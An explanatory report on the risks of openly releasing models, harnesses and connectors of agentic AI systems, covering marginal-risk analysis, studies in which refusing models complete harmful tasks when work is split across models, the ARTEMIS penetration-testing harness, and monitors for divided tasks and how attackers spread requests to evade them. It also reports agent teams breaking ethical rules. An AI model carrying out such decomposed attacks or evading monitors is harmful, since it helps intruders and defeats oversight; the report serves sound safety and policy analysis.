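# Release risks of openly publishing components of multi-model agentic AI systems

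## What a multi-model agentic system is made of and what publishing a part means

An agentic AI system consists of one or more AI models that run in a loop with tools, which lets them take actions as well as write text. Many coordinate several models, with one planning the work while others search the web, edit files or operate a laboratory instrument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, identifies the ability to act directly on other systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

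Multi-model agentic systems are easy to split into parts, and any part that someone can publish separately is a component. A company can publish a model and keep its other software private, a student can publish software and let users supply the model, and a third person can combine the two without asking either of them. Researchers, businesses and security teams make good use of published components, but people who want to commit fraud or break into networks also get the same files. Disputes about release are largely about how much a publication adds to what those people could already do.

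### A harmless task, step by step

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a research feature with a typical design. In one test, agents had to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a US share index. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a single agent searching one step at a time failed to find the answer, but a team of agents found it.

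The question first reaches the harness, or scaffold, which is the code that runs the models, divides the work among them, gives them tools and keeps their records. The harness passes the question to an orchestrating model, which writes a plan and saves it in a separate store. The model can hold only about 200,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, so on a long job it would otherwise lose access to the plan.

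The orchestrating model then splits the job, perhaps by company, and starts sub-agents, which are model instances that each get one part of the larger task from the harness. Each sub-agent receives a goal, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on its task. Vague instructions caused problems in early versions. When sub-agents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025.

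A model produces only text, so a sub-agent cannot open a web page by itself. It writes a request to a tool connector, which is software that lets a model operate another program or service. The connector carries out the request and returns the result as text. The sub-agent reads the result and either makes another request or reports back. The orchestrating model collects the reports and starts more sub-agents if names are still missing. At the end, another agent matches the statements to their sources, and the user gets the list.

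All the tools in this example only read information. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates such retrieval tools from execution tools, which write files, send emails or run commands. In the paper's example of updating a file, a planning model sets out the steps, and an acting model calls one tool to read the file, composes the new text, and calls another tool to write it. This is the same loop as in the board-member search. What a system can do to the outside world depends heavily on its connectors and their permissions.

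### What each part gives a stranger

A model's weights are the numbers set by training. A developer releases a model with open weights by publishing those numbers, so that anyone can run and alter the model on their own machines. People often call these releases "open source", although most leave out the training data and code, and the EU's AI Act applies its own legal test. Anyone who downloads the weights gets most of the system's raw ability and the means to remove the model's refusals, and the supplier can't cut them off by closing an account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing.

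The largest models need powerful hardware and considerable skill (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*), so few people can retrain one. But one capable team can remove a model's refusals and repost it for everyone else. Even then, the weights produce only text without a harness and connectors.

A published harness shows others how to split a task, recover when a tool fails, and resume a long job where it stopped. This engineering is valuable because, according to Anthropic, getting from a prototype to a reliable product often takes most of the effort. But a harness does nothing until someone connects it to a model, either one with open weights or a closed one they pay to access. ARTEX, for example, is an attack framework that has no model of its own. An attack framework is a harness for penetration testing (attacking a computer system with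 its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) that can also be used for real intrusions.

Publishing the harness is fairly common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that 7 had a public harness. An earlier survey, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025), found public code for 33 of 67 systems. The earlier index included many academic projects, while the later one concentrated on major products, so the two figures do not show that developers have become less open. The earlier index also recorded the availability of weights, data, code and scaffolding separately, which is useful because a developer may publish any one of them and withhold the rest.

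A tool connector on its own lets a stranger connect a model to one program or service, but it usually doesn't include the password. Connectors are more useful when they follow a common format, because one written for one agent will often work with another. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents supported such a format, the Model Context Protocol. Prompts and skill files give a model written instructions for doing a type of job, so publishing them shares know-how. Anthropic has published sample prompts from its research feature, and its advice includes rules of thumb such as using one agent and three to ten tool calls to find a simple fact, and more than ten sub-agents for complex research. Anyone can copy such a file in seconds, but a competent person could write a passable one in an afternoon.

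A list of a system's parts does not show what the system is allowed to do. Dutta and Moharir (2026) observe in *AgentRiskBOM* that a software inventory may show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval. Of the 13 open-source agents they catalogued, 7 combined high autonomy with tools from the upper risk tiers. The person who assembles the system sets the agent's permissions, and the publisher of a component has little control over them.

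### Four differences from a single text model

An agentic system acts by itself. When a chatbot contributes to harm, a person usually has to act on its output, for example by deploying malicious code it wrote. Casper and colleagues contrast this with agents that can break into websites directly. A malicious user with such an agent needs less skill and does less work, and has one fewer point at which to give up, make a mistake or change their mind.

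It can also divide work among models with different strengths and different safeguards, meaning measures against misuse such as trained refusals, account monitoring or access checks. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with the stronger Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 models as sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Teamwork probably accounts for only part of that gain. On a separate public test of web browsing, the number of tokens spent explained 80% of the variation in performance, and teams spend far more tokens. Dividing work can also weaken safeguards, because a sub-agent that is given one innocent-looking part of a job has little basis for refusing it.

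A harness can also keep many tasks running at once for hours. Anthropic's orchestrating model typically starts three to five sub-agents together, each using several tools in parallel, which cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Attackers have to pay for tokens too, which limits misuse somewhat, but this limit weakens as models get cheaper.

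Finally, the parts are replaceable. Staufer and colleagues found that 9 of the 30 agents let users choose among models from different suppliers. If one supplier's model refuses a request, or the supplier closes the account, the operator can switch the harness to another model. Replacement also defeats subtler safeguards. Tse and colleagues consider removing hazardous material from training data one of the most durable protections for open weights, but they concede that a search tool can supply the same material while the model is working. Nobody oversees the whole system. Only 4 of the 30 agents had a published safety document about the agent itself, and the Singapore Consensus accepts that no single actor can ensure that agents are safe.

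### The case for and against open release

Supporters of openness argue that it lets outside researchers check a developer's statements against the model itself, and that some research into how models work internally is impossible without the weights. A hospital or bank can also run an open model on its own machines to look for security flaws without sending sensitive data to a supplier. Wide access lets people adapt models to languages and trades that large companies neglect, and it makes everyone less dependent on a few firms.

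Security specialists have already had this argument about hacking tools. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) quotes the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which described a general consensus that open security tools help defenders more than adversaries, many of whom would get the tools anyway. The precedent is useful but imperfect, because the older tools needed a skilled operator and an agentic system supplies some of that skill. François and colleagues also wrote up a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University convened to advance open approaches to safety, so one would expect them to favour the comparison.

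The main argument against open release is that it is permanent. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them, whereas the supplier of a closed model can watch for abuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Code is much the same, because anyone can make a fork, an independent copy that they can keep and change, and the fork survives if the author deletes the original. Tse and colleagues add that a release becomes available to curious amateurs and well-funded criminal groups on the same day, and the publisher cannot give access to one group without the other.

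Closed models are not secure either, since users get around their refusals with prompts and sometimes retrain them through the supplier's own service. Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework of Tse and colleagues, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then opened access more widely and published the weights last. Staging allows time for testing and patching, but the weights still can't be recalled once they are published.

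### Marginal risk

Both sides can be right about everything above and still disagree about a particular release. Settling that disagreement requires estimating marginal risk, which is the risk with the release minus the risk without it, given what people could already obtain or build. Marginal risk can be negative, in which case the release makes people safer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a six-step procedure for assessing it, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right way to judge openness.

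Kapoor and colleagues applied a six-step risk analysis to the automated discovery of software flaws. The analyst first identifies the threat and who poses it, in this case anyone from lone hackers to states. The second step is to assess the risk without open models, and here attackers already had free tools for finding flaws. The third is to list existing defences, such as layered security and rewards for people who report flaws. The fourth is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024, the team knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with them. The fifth is to assess how easily defenders could respond, for instance by using the same models to test their own software. The last is to state the assumptions, above all that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

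The team concluded that the marginal risk was low. It reached the opposite conclusion when it applied the same procedure to fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had already caused clear harm and good defences were hard to find. The team also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six could still be right, but on their own they could not show that open models had increased the risk.

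The cybersecurity assessment by Kapoor and colleagues needs to be redone. They assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence, but the Singapore Consensus now reports that new models abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1000%. Defenders can use those discoveries too, so the finding does not by itself reverse the conclusion.

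Kapoor and colleagues note that the method does not weigh benefits against risks, leaves out what is lost by not releasing, and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that if developers compare each open release only with the models already available, every release raises the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each add 5% to the existing risk raise it by 63% in total, though none looks alarming by itself. A fixed reference date would help, but it would ignore what attackers can get today.

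The US government applied the same kind of reasoning in 2024. Under a presidential order, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied powerful models with widely available weights. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor the field and act if capabilities grew. NTIA called the marginal cyber risk uncertain, partly because attackers already had free tools and might not change their habits. It also judged that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help towards biological or chemical weapons than the internet did.

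The NTIA report is now dated. By mid-2026, according to the Singapore Consensus, models outperformed PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical misuse, and many misuse incidents involved open weights. NTIA's conclusion also concerned weights, not harnesses or connectors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open weights add compared with closed models.

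### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish an attack framework. The number of successful intrusions over one year is the number of attackers times the number of targets per attacker times the success rate. All the figures below are invented.

| Invented scenario | Attackers | Targets each | Success rate | Intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 100 | 10 | 2% | 20 |
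| Release, only attackers use the tool | 300 | 50 | 1% | 150 |
| Release, defenders use it too | 300 | 50 | 0.1% | 15 |

In the second scenario, the marginal risk is 130 extra intrusions. The average attempt is less likely to succeed because newcomers are less skilled and automated attempts are less careful, but the number of attempts rises from 1,000 to 15,000. In the third scenario, the marginal risk is minus 5, meaning the release led to five fewer intrusions.

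Whether the release does good or harm therefore depends on whether the success rate falls by a larger factor than attempts rise. Attempts have risen fifteenfold, so the success rate must fall to less than a fifteenth of its old level, from 2% to below about 0.13%, for the release to reduce the number of successful attempts. A test showing that the tool fails 99 times in 100 would not be enough, because a 1% success rate is still above that threshold.

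Uneven adoption makes this harder. If half of all targets use the tool and attackers strike at random, there are still about 83 intrusions. Getting back to 20 requires protecting roughly 96% of targets, but small organisations often patch late or not at all. The defenders' figure also has the least evidence behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds little concrete evidence on how well such protective measures work against AI-related harm, and notes that tools for finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

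The baseline can also change. Suppose all 100 original attackers would have built an equally good tool without the release. They would have tried 50 targets each at a 1% success rate, for 50 intrusions instead of 20, so the harm attributable to the release falls from 130 intrusions to 100. Those 100 come from the 200 newcomers, who could not have built the tool. If the newcomers could also have rented a similar tool or found another free one, the difference would drop to zero. The difference also shrinks over time. The Singapore Consensus puts open weights only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, so an ability that is scarce this year may be free the next. In the defended scenario, self-built tools strengthen the case for release, because the comparison becomes 15 intrusions with the release against 50 without it, provided the defenders would not have had an equivalent tool anyway.

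## Combining models that are each safe: the Berkeley experiment

A marginal-risk estimate depends on what attackers can already obtain, including other models. Developers often test a new model only by itself before they release it. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, UC Berkeley researchers Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that such a test can miss much of the risk. They paired capable models that refuse harmful requests with weaker models that usually comply. The pairs generally completed harmful tasks more often than either model did alone, and sometimes far more often.

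This works because many harmful tasks combine a difficult part that is harmless in itself with an easy part that is harmful. The strong model does the difficult part, which it has no reason to refuse, and the weak model does the rest. The attacker never has to jailbreak the strong model (trick it into ignoring its safety training), so better refusal training would not necessarily help.

In the version of their paper published in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Jones and colleagues call a model safe with respect to a task if it cannot accomplish that task by itself, either because it refuses or because it isn't capable enough. They rejected defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce harmful output. Under that definition, a spell-checker would count as unsafe because it corrects any text, while a powerful new model could count as safe even if it supplied the hard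 part of an attack.

### How the experiment worked

The attacker in the experiment has a set of models. At each turn, the attacker chooses one and writes it a prompt, drawing on all the earlier answers. The attack succeeds if an answer passes a fixed test, such as being a working malicious program. The experiment has to limit the attacker's own abilities, because someone who could do the job unaided would succeed with any set of models. The team therefore focused on automated attacks, in which a person sets the strategy in advance and the models carry it out.

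The experiment used four kinds of task, and in two of them a person decided how to divide the work between the models. The first of these two was to write a working program that contained a particular security flaw, with 300 combinations of program and flaw. The team tried three versions of Claude 3 as the strong model and five open-weight models from Meta and Mistral as the weak one. The second was to make realistic nude images of people in 300 described scenes, using OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and a weaker open model, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

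For hacking scripts (130 examples) and manipulative tweets, the weak model decided how to divide the task. It gave the strong model harmless related tasks and used the answers to help with the original one. The tweets had to lower particular readers' opinion of a politician, and GPT-4 simulated those readers.

Each language model also attempted the tasks alone, both in a single step and with the same division of work but doing every part itself. The second comparison matters because dividing a task might help even without a second model. The table gives the better of the two solo results for each model.

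| Task | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code: Llama 2 70B with Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code: Mistral 7B with Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Flawed code: Mixtral 8x7B with Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Hacking scripts: Mixtral 8x7B with Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Images in unrealistic settings: Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |

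The strong and weak models failed for different reasons. Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet refused at least 96% of the requests for hacking scripts, while the Mistral models answered 99% of them, usually badly.

Jones and colleagues emphasize the jump from 3% to 43% most, but some other results are less dramatic. Mistral 7B alone produced working but flawed code in a quarter of its attempts, so it is a stretch to call it safe even by the paper's own definition. Mixtral gained nothing from the smallest Claude model. Llama 2 13B reached only 4% with Opus, apparently because it could not do even the easy part. Pairing helps most when the weak model cannot do the whole task but can do its share. It may also help more on harder tasks. The improvement on tweets was 5% when they had to sway one simulated reader and 33% when they had to sway two at once.

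### What this means for a release decision

The risk added by publishing a model's weights can vary greatly depending on which other models are available. On the flawed-code test, publishing Llama 2 70B would raise the best available score by about 3 percentage points if there were no other models. If Claude 3 Opus is already on sale, the same release raises the score by 43 points. If attackers also have Mistral 7B, the release adds little or nothing, because they can already reach 50% by combining those two models.

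The reverse is also true. If people already have Llama 2 70B on their computers, the release of Opus adds 39 points, although Opus scores zero when tested alone. The developer of the strong model could run a careful safety test, find nothing, and still cause most of the increase. The two developers' contributions can't be added together, because 43 and 39 make 82 and the pair scores only 43. Each contribution is correct for its own baseline, but there is no obvious way to divide the responsibility.

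A model's risk can also change after release, because every new model creates new combinations, so Jones and colleagues want developers to keep reassessing a model for as long as people use it. This matters most for open weights, which nobody can recall. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open model further on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in dangerous ability between the open model and a stronger closed one, and that the gain grew with each newer closed model. A test on the day of release therefore cannot show how dangerous published weights will be two years later.

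Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had already argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that safety depends mostly on how and where people use a model. Their main example is the phishing email. The text may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the malicious part is a linked page that the model never sees. To refuse every phishing request, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful in any context. For most misuse, they recommend putting the main defences outside the model and testing models for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

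### Doubts about the inference

A person could often do the weak model's part. A competent programmer can easily add a known flaw to a working program, so an attacker with that skill would need only the strong model and would gain almost nothing from the weak model's weights. The weights would help more if the attacker lacked that skill or wanted thousands of flawed programs, too many to edit by hand. The experiment was designed around automation, so it provides little evidence of how many real attackers fit either description.

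The tasks were also short, each requiring one program, one image or three tweets. GPT-4 graded the code because hiring experts to check all 12,000 programs would have cost too much, and even some of the researchers struggled to judge the programs without AI help. Nobody used the results against a real target. An attacker with a flawed program still has to get someone to install it, and a script that passes grading may fail on a defended network. The 43% measures success at producing a file, so it would be a mistake to use it as the intrusion success rate in a marginal-risk calculation.

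Attackers may also have simpler options than combining models. The team did not try hard to jailbreak the strong models, and concedes that better jailbreaks might have beaten the pairs on some tasks. An attacker who removes the refusals from an open model strong enough for the whole task needs no second model. Open-weight models follow the best closed models closely, so many tasks that need a pair this year may need only one model next year. Pairing would then matter mainly for the hardest tasks that closed models can do.

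### Newer models and agents

The models in the 2024 experiment are now obsolete, but the effect also appears in newer ones. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 50 biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weak models usually get wrong. It defines misuse uplift as the attacker's success rate with the strong model's help minus the weak model's success rate alone. GPT-5 answered 1% of the questions correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. The score rose to 51% when a weak open model split the questions into smaller ones for GPT-5 and combined its answers. The weak model alone did little better than guessing.

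The 2025 study also compared dividing the work among models with jailbreaking. On GPT-5, the best of four jailbreaks scored only 19%, far below division. The two methods were about equal on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and jailbreaks did better on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Division is therefore most useful against the models that refuse most reliably, and it may become more common as refusals improve. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and answering them correctly falls far short of demonstrating a working capability.

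Stronger models also seem to give attackers more useful answers. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one open model to split 600 harmful goals into harmless-looking questions and recombine the answers, and varied only the model that answered the questions. Within two families of open models, four AI judges tended to rate the larger models' answers as more useful for the harmful goal. DeepSeek's model refused 11% of the questions outright, and its answers were comparatively less useful to the attacker. GPT-5.2 more often refused only in part, which left useful fragments. So even if safety is not a property of one model, a model's own safeguards can still reduce the risk.

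Liao and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect the effect. Let R be the probability that the combined answers are harmful, and R* what that probability would be if a model had learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. With k questions and an average excess prediction error of Δ on each, they prove that |R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2). As models improve, Δ shrinks and R must approach R*, so if the training data contain the scattered ingredients of something harmful, a good enough model will supply them. But the bound is loose. With five questions and an error of 0.02, the two probabilities could still differ by 22 percentage points, and the theorem does not imply that every larger model is more dangerous.

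Agents make the result more relevant to real attacks, because they carry out the steps themselves. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave seven agents 253 harmful office and computing tasks, such as stealing data or falsifying records, in a test environment. The models behind them included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3. Six of the seven completed at most 2.8% of the tasks when given them whole. These six completed between 43% and 68% when given the same tasks in pieces, with no memory of the earlier pieces. A small open model with its refusals removed did not refuse any tasks but failed to complete any, so removing refusals was not enough on its own.

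In that experiment, however, the same agent did all the pieces, and GPT-4o, a closed model, divided the tasks. The attacker didn't need a weak open model, so withholding one would not have prevented the result.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, came closer to repeating the original pairing. They built on ARTEMIS, a multi-agent harness for penetration testing, and put OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in charge of sub-agents running the closed GPT-5.2. Alone, gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult security exercises, but as supervisor it solved 37% to 40%. Jones and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that having a weak model repeatedly call a strong one would be more effective than the arrangement they used. GPT-5.2 probably supplied most of the skill, while the open model supplied the plan and hid the overall aim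 from the sub-agents. The exercises were puzzles with known solutions, but attackers had already used a similar division of work in 2025, when they split real intrusions into innocent-looking tasks for Claude Code.

### Testing combinations

Nobody can test every combination of models. Jones and colleagues tried all 15 pairings of five weak and three strong models on writing flawed code, but a hundred weak models and twenty strong ones would make 2,000 pairs, before counting larger groups or different ways to divide the work. Their results suggest testing only with the strongest models as a shortcut, since four of the five weak models did best with the strongest Claude model. A developer about to publish a model's weights could test it with the best commercially available closed models, and a developer of a closed model could test it with the best open-weight models after removing their refusals.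 Both would need to repeat the test when an important new model appears.

The shortcut would miss some problems, because teams can behave differently from their members even without a malicious user. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 business and software tasks. The teams met business goals better but broke ethical rules more, because sub-agents concentrated on their own narrow problems and lost sight of rules that applied to the whole job. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar failure in six leading models when one model delegates work to others. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) adds that a team that behaves much like a single agent on one task may not do so on the next. Testing a few well-chosen pairs can therefore reveal a danger, but it cannot show that other combinations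 or tasks are safe.

### Detecting divided tasks

Suppliers can also look for divided tasks while people use their models. How well this works depends mostly on how much information the monitor has. The 2025 study by Brown and colleagues scored monitors on a standard scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A safety filter that read one question at a time scored 0.60 on divided tasks, or 0.76 after training on examples. A larger model that was given each user's most suspicious past questions scored 0.86, although attackers could cause many false alarms by mixing in harmless questions.

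Monitors do better still when the whole task is in one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups and reported scores of up to 0.95 on divided tasks. But all the monitors did poorly at giving their first warning between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. A warning is of limited use once the agent has sent the stolen data.

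An attacker can spread the pieces over several accounts, so Brown and colleagues' monitor groups similar requests from different users and sends suspicious groups to another model for review. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 66% of attacks, while a monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55%. Both wrongly refused a request in about 1.5% of harmless conversations. The advantage shrinks as the share of harmless traffic grows, and a real supplier's traffic probably contains a much smaller share of attacks. Liao and colleagues propose a related method, a small model that finds past questions serving the same hidden purpose even when their topics differ.

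All these monitors depend on one supplier seeing enough of the pieces. An attacker can buy access from several suppliers, and may run the weak model on their own computer, where no supplier can see its share of the work. Jones and colleagues suggest checking for harmful results later, for example by having code-sharing sites scan for planted flaws. Such scans could catch a flawed program that someone uploads, but not a hacking script that the attacker runs privately.

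## ARTEMIS: what a multi-agent harness adds to the same models

The Berkeley researchers varied the models and kept the code around them simple. A later Stanford-led study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), also varied the code, running some of the same models in several harnesses. The researchers had ten professionals, six existing agents and their own multi-agent harness, ARTEMIS, look for flaws in a live university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. The study appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

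A version of ARTEMIS using several companies' models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. With GPT-5 alone, ARTEMIS made six valid findings, while two other harnesses running the same model made four each.

### How ARTEMIS works

ARTEMIS has a supervisor, sub-agents and a checking module. The harness first turns the assignment into a long, nested to-do list, which helps the supervisor stay on task for hours. The supervisor then starts sub-agents, reads their logs, sends them further instructions and stops them. ARTEMIS sets no fixed limit on the number of sub-agents. In the test, up to eight ran at once, and the average was just under three.

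A separate module writes each sub-agent's instructions, which cover the tools the task will probably need, how the sub-agent should behave and the limits of the permitted area. The sub-agents run on a modified fork of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI had already published the Codex code, so ARTEMIS itself builds on a released component.

When a sub-agent reports a flaw, the checking module assesses whether the report makes sense, is in scope and is new, then tries to reproduce the flaw. Failed reports go back to the supervisor with an explanation, and the rest get a severity rating and a write-up. If the supervisor declares the job finished while time remains, the harness summarises the work, clears the model's context and starts another session.

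### The test and its results

Each professional received $2,000 and had up to 10 hours of active work. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 counted. Valid findings earned points for technical difficulty and for severity, with 8 severity points for a critical flaw and 1 for an informational one. False reports lost no points.

| Tester | Models | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
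| Best professional | None | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed version | Five models as supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, single-model version | GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |
| Incalmo | GPT-5 | None | None |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | None (refused) | None |
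| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | None (refused) | None |

The ranking depends on how findings are scored. Two professionals each made 13 valid findings, so the mixed version of ARTEMIS would have come third by number of valid findings.

The GPT-5 rows are the fairest comparison for what the harness added. ARTEMIS scored 1.4 times as much as Codex and 2.7 times as much as CyAgent, mostly because it found more serious or more difficult flaws. Part of the gap came from persistence, since Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours. Both mostly reported issues that a routine scan would find. These results come from single runs on one network, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for statistical tests.

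The advantage disappeared on short puzzles. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference the team attributes to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, reached 55% in plain CyAgent. ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge, so it may mainly help a model organise a long job, and a puzzle with one target needs little organising.

The mixed version of ARTEMIS scored nearly twice as high as the other version in the table, but the two have no model in common, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing models. The mixed version also rotated its supervisor between sessions among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in security knowledge between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Their other results fit this explanation poorly, because Sonnet 4 was only slightly ahead of GPT-5 in CyAgent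 and well behind it on Cybench. Better supervisors, the rotation or luck could explain the gap equally well.

### The harness also changed what the models refused

Claude Code and MAPTA refused the assignment, but ARTEMIS met no refusals with the same models. Lin and colleagues conclude that the design of the harness and its prompts got around the models' refusals. GPT-5 also did the work in Codex and CyAgent, and Sonnet 4 did it in CyAgent, so refusal seems to depend on the combination of model and harness.

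Newer models are similarly sensitive. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how often six models behaved safely in four set-ups. The average gap between a model's best and worst set-up ranged from 6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 28 for DeepSeek V3.2. A developer that tests refusals only in its own harness therefore cannot be confident about how the model will behave in someone else's.

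### Costs, false reports and missed flaws

The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour and the mixed-model version $59, compared with roughly $60 for a professional. The paper's abstract gives both the 82% accuracy and the $18 price, but the 82% belongs to the mixed-model version. Only 55% of the GPT-5 version's reports were valid. If spending was even over time, each valid finding cost about $30 with GPT-5 and $66 with the mixed models, excluding the cost of weeding out false reports.

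Eight of the ten professionals made no invalid reports. Of the GPT-5 version's five invalid reports, four were wrong and one was a duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a default password because the server had returned a code meaning "OK". The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

Graphical interfaces caused ARTEMIS's most serious miss. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access web page. ARTEMIS found the page but reported only minor faults in it and moved on. Working in text helped ARTEMIS with an old server whose web page modern browsers would not load. The professionals gave up on that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

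The team later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. This suggests it could carry out the attacks but often failed to notice the flaws. Better models could well overcome this weakness without any change to the harness.

### What a test with permission cannot show

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally block. The study therefore measures how well ARTEMIS finds flaws, but gives little evidence of whether it would get past defenders trying to stop it. Neither ARTEMIS nor the professionals had to stay hidden or get stolen data out. The best professionals often used one flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw and look for the next one. A real intruder usually has to get further in, so the ranking may overstate ARTEMIS's ability as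 an attacker.

Other conditions limited ARTEMIS. The rules banned phishing and destructive actions, and a researcher watched every session, ready to stop it. A criminal could run many copies for weeks against many organisations and might need only one way in. The 82% is the share of reports that were correct, not a success rate for real intrusions, which these results don't provide.

### Why the team published the code

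Lin and colleagues argue that defenders need tools like ARTEMIS because human testing is too expensive to do continuously and the commercial autonomous testers are closed and inaccessible to many organisations. They also want to give regulators evidence and let other researchers repeat the work. They call the marginal risk of release minimal because similar tools are already public and new ones are easy to build. The university fixed all the flaws before publication. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues have since built their test of account monitoring on ARTEMIS, so the release has already been of some use to defenders.

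The argument about marginal risk is hard to reconcile with the paper's main result. If ARTEMIS is much better than the public alternatives, their existence does not show that publishing it adds little risk. The argument must then depend on how easily an attacker could have built something as good.

*Cybench* (2024) also defended publishing its agent, CyAgent, partly on the grounds that related projects had already released their code. The ARTEMIS paper cites this reasoning, and so does *MobileCybench* (2026), which published a harness and test environments for finding flaws in mobile apps. Each team may be right that its own release added little, but none has estimated the total, and small increases can add up to a large one as the baseline moves. The MobileCybench team found 23 new flaws and sensibly described only those that were already public.

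### The 2024 studies that withheld their prompts

Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois had made the opposite choice in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). It withheld the agent's prompt and background documents because it judged that the harm from publishing them would outweigh the benefit. The group had given a single GPT-4 agent 15 test websites with different flaws, and the agent exploited 73% of them within five tries. On about 50 real websites that looked neglected, it found one flaw.

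Two months later, the group tested LLM agents on 15 real, publicly known flaws that some owners might not yet have fixed. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4 exploited 87% of them with the published description and 7% without it. OpenAI asked the group not to publish the prompt, so they offered it only on request.

The group then built a team of agents for the harder case where the attacker has no description of the flaw. A planner explored the website, a manager chose among six specialist agents, and the specialists attempted the attacks. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, found that the team exploited 42% of 14 flaws within five tries, twice the rate of a single GPT-4 agent. On a single try, the team's success rate was 4.3 times the single agent's,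 so an attacker without the harness could make up some of the difference by retrying. An earlier version of the study, which *AutoPentest* (2025) cites, reported 53% of 15 flaws. The group withheld both code and prompts, again at OpenAI's request.

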